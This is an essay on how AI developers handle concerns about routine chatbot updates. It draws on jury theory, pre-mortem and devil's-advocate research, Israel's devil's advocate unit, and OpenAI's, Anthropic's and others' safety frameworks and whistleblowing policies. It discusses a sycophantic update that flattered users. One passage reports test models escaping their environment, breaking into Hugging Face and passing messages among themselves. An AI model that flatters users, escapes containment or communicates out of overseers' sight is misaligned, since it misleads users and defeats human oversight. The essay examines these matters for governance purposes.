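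People with a veto can also object too little. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) explains a result by the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. When a conviction needs a unanimous jury, one juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror who thinks this through may take the others' votes as evidence of guilt and suppress a real doubt. The same reasoning applies to a launch. If nine of ten reviewers approve an update and their judgements are independent, the lone objector has about a 2 per cent chance of being right, lower than the 5 per cent chance that an objection to an unreviewed update would be right. Bostrom and colleagues would advise that reviewer to set a higher bar before using a veto.

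But the nine may have approved the update because they all saw the same A/B test. In that case, their approvals together count for little more than one approval, and the chance that the objector is right is about 19 per cent. The quickest way to find out is to ask them what they looked at. Feddersen himself cautioned that the model describes incentives rather than how people reason, and leaves out deliberation. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, argued that unanimity does well again once jurors can talk to each other or a trial can end without a verdict. A hold gives a launch review something like that third outcome, in addition to approval and rejection.

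### Which of these numbers exist

Some companies and regulators have published rates that resemble *b*. The FCA studied more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* (Out-Law News) reports that 1.6 per cent of all the changes and 3.8 per cent of the major ones caused an incident. Replacing the invented 5 per cent with these rates makes the hold worth about 3 or 7 units, respectively. Rydberg (2026) gives a much higher rate in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, but he counts changes that merely failed to improve their target as well as those that made something worse. His article also advertises Spotify's testing software. A company has to define "bad" before it can measure its own rate.

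InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that Airbnb's guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month and that the company stopped roughly 20 per cent of those after review. That share is not an estimate of *p*, because metrics raised the flags and an experiment that Airbnb stopped was not necessarily a bad one. It is close to the 17 per cent in the example only by coincidence.

An AI company could estimate *b* from its record of rollbacks and later complaints, and *D* from what past delays cost it. It could estimate *q* from its own holds if it recorded the findings from each one. *L* is harder to estimate because much of the loss falls on users and never appears in the company's accounts. No AI developer has published *s* or *f* for its testers' unquantified concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether a flag means a fault is about three and a half times more likely, as in the example, or no more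 likely.

Even a company itself would need a long time to measure those two rates from launches alone. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. At that pace, if 5 per cent of updates were bad, OpenAI would see one bad update every four years, and testers would correctly flag one every ten. The company would learn faster by recording testers' impressions of every candidate version, including the many that never launch, and having other people examine a sample of both flagged and unflagged versions. Giving testers vetoes would leave even less evidence from launches, since users never try a blocked update.

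## Do pre-mortems and appointed devil's advocates bring out real concerns?

A hold can only catch a fault that somebody has flagged, and people keep many worries to themselves because they defer to rank or expect to be asked for proof. Managers often use one of two exercises to draw out these worries. In a *pre-mortem*, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. A *devil's advocate* is a person appointed to argue against a proposal, whatever their own view. Experiments give some support to both, but an appointed critic is a poor substitute for a colleague who really disagrees.

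### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem, which *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes in five steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone for a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Each person then reads one reason aloud, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps taking turns until someone has recorded every reason. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. An earlier version, which the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* adapts for American forecasters, takes about an hour.

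A pre-mortem makes it people's job to find flaws, whereas mentioning one in an ordinary meeting holds things up. Klein describes a team making software for military planners. One member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. On another project, a senior executive noticed that the team had no time to prepare its business case before a company review, which nobody had brought up in 90 minutes of discussion.

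Klein chose these examples to promote his own method. They show that a pre-mortem can bring out a concern that an ordinary meeting missed, but not how often it does.

### The 30 per cent claim

Klein cited one study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. He said it found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". According to Collins in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so "correctly" was Klein's addition, and the extra reasons could be useful or worthless.

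Later experiments mostly measured confidence. As Collins reports, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been too confident in the plan, which can't be determined from their ratings.

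Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. The effect was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but the estimate is rough because each condition had only some 18 students. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not detectably differ between students who did the pre-mortem in a group and those who did it alone, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

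The best evidence that pre-mortems find real problems comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan, taken from a real project, to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the rare, serious problems that the project's planners had missed. The experiment had only about 20 teams, so the result needs repeating.

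Fewer results come from outside the classroom. In one study, 52 army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six timed field exercises, half after a pre-mortem and half after a standard military review of the plan. They committed fewer fouls after the pre-mortem and took no longer.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but it also made them blame the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they did anything to improve their results. They were working alone on their own performance, so a product team might behave differently. But a launch team could easily blame an imagined failure on hostile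 journalists and unreasonable users, and leave out the model's behaviour.

### Appointed critics and real ones

Devil's advocacy has a longer research record than pre-mortems. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that it led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) tested it on a problem much like a launch review. In a *hidden profile*, each member of a group holds a different clue, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal conflict, and Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising one another's ideas constructively.

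Devil's advocacy beats unstructured discussion, but in experiments it has worked less well than genuine disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared the two using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement was more effective than devil's advocacy at preventing groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), reviewing their own experiments on groups of two to seven, likewise concluded that staged dissent reduces this bias, but by less than genuine dissent does.

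Real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds to see whether they would keep investing in a losing one. Groups did so less when their members had disagreed from the start and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier for the person who disagreed to speak up, though the result doesn't establish that.

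### Why listeners discount an assigned argument

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tried to isolate what a real dissenter adds. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and exchanged arguments with three other people, whose contributions the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third, person B, either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was B's true opinion, and others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were identical. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

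People who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view. A sincere dissenter was better at getting people to reconsider the question. Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that knowing somebody really believes the opposite jolts people into rethinking, whereas you "can't argue with the person who's pretending".

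Insincerity cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a follow-up, Nemeth's team told some participants what the devil's advocate really thought. Even when that view matched the position the advocate had to argue, an authentic dissenter led to more and better solutions than the advocate did. Playing the role seems to weaken an argument even when the speaker means it. If so, a company that makes its most persistent critic the official devil's advocate may weaken that person's arguments.

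A devil's advocate also objects to every update, so the objection by itself is not evidence that a particular update is bad. In the earlier invented example, a tester's flag raised the chance that an update was bad from 5 to 17 per cent before anyone had read the reasons, whereas a devil's advocate's objection would leave it at 5 per cent. The advocate's reasons may still be excellent, but the listener has to judge them without the extra evidence that an informed colleague was worried.

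### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent devil's advocate unit for decades. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise because Israeli intelligence officers were committed to a theory, later known as "the conception", that the two countries would not go to war. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, the army set up the unit on the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely.

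The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, relaying a report by Israel's Channel 12, reports that the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before the 7 October 2023 attack from Gaza that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were notes, dated 21 and 26 September, to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government, whereas the Challenger engineers' objection never reached decision-makers that senior.

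Even so, the army's own inquiry found an entrenched belief that Hamas was too intimidated to invade, and found that officers dismissed or reinterpreted any information to the contrary, the Jerusalem Post reports. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials explained away five signs on the last evening and night alone, including dozens of mobile phone SIM cards coming into use. A separate team under a reserve general, Sami Turgeman, found that the head of military intelligence had refused a request for a meeting to assess the situation after Hamas operatives activated Israeli SIM cards, Israel National News reported. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, recalls that in the weeks before the attack the Israeli media were marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war and asking whether such a failure could happen again.

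Commanders may have ignored the unit partly because disagreeing was its job. Even if its head believed every word of the notes, a reader could not have known that from the objection alone. But sincerity does not seem to have been enough, since commanders also ignored people with no such role. Lawfare describes a non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that numerous junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm.

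The unit's warnings may also have been too general to act on. "Confrontation" could mean anything from rocket fire to an invasion, and each calls for different preparations. Commanders would also have remembered how often the unit had warned of things that never happened, a figure that outsiders don't have. The Cipher Brief concludes that Israeli intelligence had no effective way of questioning its assumptions, even though it had a unit for that purpose. A company that appoints a standing critic for its launch reviews could likewise end up circulating regular, well-written objections that nobody has to answer.

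### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model could argue against every launch at almost no cost, and it has no career to protect. *Adaptive Planning* (2024), a case study from Michigan Technological University's psychology department, compared students' criticisms of a plan in a pre-mortem with those from a model such as GPT-4. Such a comparison can show what kinds of reasons each produces, but not whether a group that hears them makes better decisions.

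Nemeth's participants believed they were dealing with people, so her results don't establish how a meeting would treat an AI model's objection. But both reasons for discounting an appointed critic would seem to apply, since everyone would know that the model could have argued the other side on request and would object to the next update too. The model might also share the product's faults. Li and Hai found strongly correlated errors even between models from different families, and a model that tends to flatter users may not judge flattery well.

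A language model might be more useful to a tester before the meeting. A tester who feels that something is wrong with a chatbot could ask a model to search a few hundred conversations for answers that praise a bad idea, then read the results and decide whether they explain the unease. The tester could then raise the objection at the meeting as their own, with examples. This is an untested suggestion.

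### A pre-mortem for a chatbot update

Suppose OpenAI had held a pre-mortem on HH, its sycophantic update, before anyone saw the A/B results. The leader would have asked the testers, engineers and product managers to imagine that it was the middle of May and the company had been forced to withdraw the update, and to write down why. Somebody would probably have written that it flattered people, since the Model Behavior team was reportedly already discussing this. The testers would have learned little, but the product managers would have read about the flattery before they learned how much users liked HH.

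The case for holding the pre-mortem before the A/B test rests on indirect evidence. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that groups start to favour supporting information once they have reached a preliminary decision, and that commitment and confidence strengthen this bias. A good A/B result is likely to increase both. An early pre-mortem can also improve the test itself, because a team that has written "it praises bad ideas" can look for that in the trial users' conversations as well as counting thumbs-up.

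Having people write alone before they talk is better supported. This step is part of Klein's method, which did well in the torpedo experiment, although the experiment did not test it separately. Writing first also keeps people's answers independent.

Klein has people read their reasons aloud, so leaving names off departs from his procedure. *Conviction by Proxy*, an essay on raising anonymous doubts in meetings, defends the change by arguing that a group should have less reason to dismiss an anonymous doubt than a staged one, because the anonymous doubt is sincere. The essay acknowledges that this assumes insincerity is what puts listeners off, and Nemeth's follow-up gives some reason to question that. Anonymity also makes follow-up harder, because nobody can ask an anonymous colleague which conversations they had in mind. In a small team, people may guess the author anyway. A company could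 collect the answers without names and then invite the writers to pursue their concerns openly.

Pre-mortems have a weakness similar to that of devil's advocates. Because the leader has told everyone to imagine a failure, an entry on the list may be a real worry or just an obliging guess. Asking people to mark which failures they actually expect would help to separate the two. If three people independently tick "it flatters users", the team learns that they share a real concern, which the list alone would not show. None of the experiments described here included this step, but it follows from Nemeth's finding that people respond differently to an argument when they know somebody believes it.

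Each concern that people do believe then needs a named person to look into it and report back before the decision. Klein gives the whole list to the project manager, who usually has a launch date to meet. Gandhi found that imagining failure did not lead people to act, which is a reason to assign concerns more specifically, though it doesn't show that naming someone would solve the problem. For HH, that person could have been one of the testers.

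Sometimes nobody will expect any of the failures on the list. Nemeth told Schlitz how Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, handles this. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and the memo has to stand up to questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. That is her judgement, not an experimental result, but a product manager who had to write two pages against HH would at least have had to ask what the A/B test could not measure.

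## Do AI developers' safety bodies review routine chatbot updates?

An objection to a chatbot's manner has to reach someone who can delay the launch. The large AI developers have *safety governance bodies*, meaning committees, boards or officers with a defined role in safety decisions, and some of these can stop a release. But their rules mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, so they will seldom need to review a routine update that only makes a chatbot warmer or chattier. The clearest case is OpenAI, which has published extensively about its safety bodies and promised in May 2025 to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

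### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on the most serious risks. Its second version is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before HH, the sycophantic update, began reaching users. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

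OpenAI staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can ask for more tests or recommend against releasing the model as planned, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject its advice.

The framework applies to any new or updated product that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model and any incremental update that brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. HH was an incremental update. OpenAI believed at the time that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, and HH's greater tendency to flatter users would not have changed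 that assessment.

Sycophancy would also probably not have qualified as a category of its own. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A flattering chatbot as popular as ChatGPT might conceivably do a great deal of harm in total, but it would do so gradually. The requirement that a risk be measurable is a problem for any unquantified concern. OpenAI does list other capabilities for research until it can measure them, but only if they too could cause severe harm.

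The same version removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that it would address it through the Model Spec, usage policies, and misuse investigations. It was also continuing to study how its models affect people's emotional well-being.

OpenAI argues for a high bar because the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. This is reasonable, since a group that had to discuss every change of tone would have less time for bioweapons risks, but it means that some other body has to review tone.

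By August 2026 routine updates were getting more scrutiny under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That month OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default models, partly to give more focused answers with less unnecessary formatting, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a published account of a model's safety tests), includes a full assessment under the framework, even though the update was partly a change of style. OpenAI rated both new models High for biological and chemical capability and for cybersecurity, the same as the versions it had released in July.

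As chatbots have become more capable, even a routine update to the default model can now need a check for dangerous capabilities under the framework. But that check establishes whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, and a model that agreed with everything its users said could still pass it.

OpenAI published a second, narrower framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) covers "harmful manipulation" as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is closer to sycophancy than anything the Preparedness Framework tracks, though it is debatable whether a chatbot's habitual flattery counts as manipulation. OpenAI can face penalties in California for failing to follow the new framework.

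### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, whose powers do not depend on capability thresholds. In November 2025, it had four members (Fortune, 2025): its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; Adam D'Angelo; and Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee in 2024.

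The committee's powers are now part of an agreement with the state of California. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission as well as shareholders, still controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have objected, each set conditions. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even where the risk thresholds would allow the launch.

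The agreement also bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. If the committee had reviewed HH under these terms, its members could have approved the update because they believed it would help people, but not because returning users were good for business.

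Delaware gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, were not on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, noted that the two boards still had the same members in September 2026, except for Kolter. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the October deadline.

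In the Fortune interview Kolter would not discuss whether the committee had ever stopped a release, but he later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its questions and requests for data had held up other models "many other times", and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. The models and the reasons remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a chatbot's manner was ever a reason for delay.

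A change to a chatbot's personality falls within the committee's remit only if it counts as a matter of "safety and security". OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase, as Not For Private Gain complained. Nor has it published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. There is a good argument that sycophancy counts. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional over-reliance, and Kolter has described chatbots' effect on mental health as a safety matter. The California agreement also commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers.

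A more practical difficulty is that the committee relies on others to tell it about concerns. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had staff of their own to help with oversight. Kolter is allowed to attend the company's board meetings and must receive any safety information the board gets. But a tester's unease about tone would have to pass through several layers of managers to reach the board, and the managers closest to the launch would be the first to decide whether it was worth mentioning.

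Early signs of OpenAI's worst security incident may not have reached its board. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, a team at OpenAI had noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the agents crashed a server, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about any of this beforehand. A complaint that a chatbot gives excessive compliments would probably be less likely to reach the board than a report of agents secretly passing messages.

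### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve powerful models before either company released them. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and Microsoft eventually confirmed this.

It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. The California agreement of October 2025 describes the Safety and Security Committee's powers in detail but does not mention a joint board. There is also no sign that the board dealt with personality changes, since the known disputes about it concern the release of GPT-4 and new features built on that model.

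### Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Anthropic's main rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed (defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective computing power), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, decided whether the model could go ahead. They shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors.

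A change of tone would not have met the first condition. The six-month rule might have brought it into an assessment, but perhaps long after users had received it, and the assessment would have covered weapons and automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version of the policy with one built around regular risk reports, which still concentrates on catastrophic risks. Anthropic also tests its models for sycophancy and has published results in its system cards, but sycophancy was not one of the policy's thresholds. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a spokesperson said that Anthropic may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and gave the example of a delay to training for the sake of security.

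Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a written case that the risks are acceptable before launching it. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Ordinary flattery would fall well short of that level. Google DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council for extreme risks and a Responsibility and Safety Council, which considers test results before releases and has a wider remit than the framework. The Responsibility and Safety Council could in principle consider a concern about tone, but Google has not explained whether it reviews every small Gemini update.

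Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and OpenAI drew on it for the five criteria in its own framework. The August 2025 framework of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, did cover a model's behaviour, and required its rate of lying to stay below 50 per cent on a test that pressures it to be dishonest. This shows that a company can make behaviour a blocking criterion, but a limit that high is weak, and a model can be sycophantic without telling outright lies.

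These policies have a similar gap. Developers wrote them by starting from catastrophes and working backwards to the capabilities that could cause them, but faults in a chatbot's manner can appear without any gain in capability. The gap matters less if a company reviews updates for such faults separately, as OpenAI promised to start doing after the HH affair.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

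OpenAI soon began to measure more of its models' behaviour. Its system card for GPT-5, in August 2025, reported much lower sycophancy scores than for GPT-4o. In October OpenAI introduced one set of tests for mental health and another for emotional reliance, which checks whether a model encourages an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It used them to compare the August and October versions of its default model, so it was now applying such tests to updates as well as to new models.

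The public record on the four most relevant promises is mixed:

| Promise of May 2025 | Documented by November 2026 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns | OpenAI publishes tests of hallucination and deception | Which results would stop a launch, and who judges personality |
| Block launches on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good | No known case | Whether it has ever happened privately |
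| Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process | Scores for GPT-5, but no section on sycophancy in the card for the August 2026 update | Whether OpenAI still runs the test before every launch |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Detailed system cards for updates in August and October 2026 | Whether smaller updates get the same treatment |

OpenAI may still be testing for sycophancy even if a system card has no section on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, also has no section named after sycophancy, though it has chapters on health, hallucination and alignment, and a section on deceiving users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, added another mental health benchmark and also covered deception. Published scores do not show whether OpenAI now lets its deception tests block a launch.

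The August update best shows how OpenAI now handles a conflict between its tests. OpenAI ran long simulated conversations in which an artificial user tried to draw the model into bad answers. On self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3 per cent with the previous default model to 9.9 per cent with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant. On emotional reliance, the share rose from 1.1 to 3.9 per cent, but OpenAI treated the two models as broadly comparable.

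OpenAI launched the update anyway. It explained that online experiments had not shown any increase in bad answers on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This decision slightly resembles the one on HH, but differs in important ways. The August experiments tested for the harmful answers themselves, not just for whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 9.9 per cent is not an estimate of what ordinary users would see. The new model also did better on self-harm than the spring's default models, which had broken the rules in about 15 per cent of replies. And OpenAI disclosed the conflict on the day of the launch, not a week later.

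Still, OpenAI had promised to block launches based on proxy measurements, and a simulated conversation is one. Either the promise allows for exceptions, or OpenAI considered the online evidence strong enough to discount the bad score. The system card does not name the person who made that judgement or give a score that would have stopped the launch. Without such a limit, "blocking concern" can mean anything from an automatic stop to a topic for discussion.

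Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI pulled a new model in late September 2026 over those worries, and that this was likely to delay GPT-6.1. Versions of GPT-6.1 came out afterwards. The case shows that OpenAI will accept the disruption of a late cancellation, but it did so because of security, not the model's manner.

### The "new safety requirements"

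On 24 November 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills was reporting on employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. The spokesperson gave no details, and the remark could refer to any of several announcements OpenAI had made.

The first, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dates from 18 August and responded to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Two weeks after the August document, OpenAI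 confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten framework by early November. Its *Safety* page listed an updated Model Spec on 29 October but no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The April 2025 version therefore seems to have remained in force, although OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year and it still did not reflect the company's new structure.

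OpenAI had also written on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

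The most likely candidate is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which came out on 18 November, only six days before the spokesperson's remark. Timing is the only evidence for this, and the spokesperson may have meant rules that OpenAI has not published. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most settings, including whenever staff use them with tools.

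All these measures respond to models that break out of their test environments, attack other computers or help people attack them. The November safeguards also cover "misalignment at scale" after release, which could include sycophancy if OpenAI counts persistent flattery as a failure to behave as intended. No announcement is known to specify who would review a change to a chatbot's personality, or what the reviewer would have to do if a tester objected.

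## What channels do AI company staff have for raising concerns?

A tester who cannot persuade the managers in charge of a launch may still be able to use the company's internal reporting system. Most developers built these systems for whistleblowers, and the laws behind them mainly protect people who report a breach of law or a risk of mass casualties. OpenAI has also opened its system to good-faith concerns about safety in general.

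### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2026) issued a new version of its Raising Concerns Policy in January. The company asks staff to speak up about anything that "feels off", nearly the same words it had used for testers' doubts about HH, its sycophantic update of April 2025. The same sentence limits this to possible breaches of law or company policy and serious risks to health or safety. But OpenAI defines an "AI Safety Concern" more broadly, as any good-faith concern that its products could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include misleading outputs and gaps in the launch process. Employees, contractors and interns can all report concerns without measurements to support them, so a tester worried about flattery would qualify.

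OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team or report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning the reporter's identity. Compliance reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This gives a junior tester a published route to that committee, but only if Compliance forwards the concern.

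Compliance has to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information, but it doesn't have to establish whether the tester is right. In HH's case, it could have found that they did and closed the matter without forming a view on flattery. A tester would have done better to argue that the decision-makers lacked enough information because no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy.

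OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it had good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This guidance is reasonable but limited, since most of the managers on the Challenger call would probably have said their decision met all three criteria.

The policy's deadlines, two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to provide an update, appear only in the section on misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised it when the review has ended, and the launch can go ahead in the meantime. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer but found no way to appeal. Someone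 has to review a report to Compliance, which makes it more than a flag, but it falls short of a formal dissent because nobody has to rule on the objection itself.

### The other developers

In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan's own behaviour. Kaplan also helped decide whether models could go ahead, so he might have received complaints about his own decisions.

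Anthropic has an internal whistleblowing policy on breaches of law and company standards, but has not published it. A worry about a chatbot's tone would not normally involve such a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also mentions a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and a tester could raise the worry there.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine developers' whistleblowing systems as of June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, scored 29 features of each system from 0 to 10, using published policies and the companies' answers to a survey. The table gives its overall scores for the five large American developers:

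| Developer | What it has published | Anonymous reports | Who receives them | Deadline for a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | The Responsible Scaling Officer, as of December 2025 | None found | 5.7 |
| Google | Channels in its Code of Conduct | Not published | Several parties | Not published | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A full policy | Yes | Compliance, for safety concerns | 30 days for an update, for misconduct only | 5.4 |
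| Meta | A summary in its Code of Conduct | Yes, in an AI procedure it is developing | The Chief AI Officer and others, under that procedure | Not published | 4.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No policy | Not published | Not published | Not published | 1.0 |

The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a bad system. The order of the top three means little. For example, OpenAI got zero for two-way anonymous reporting although its policy provides for it, and full marks there would have raised its overall score to about 5.6. It is more telling that all nine developers got zero for measuring how well their systems work, including how often people who report concerns suffer retaliation. AIWI does credit Anthropic with a general promise to monitor compliance with its policy.

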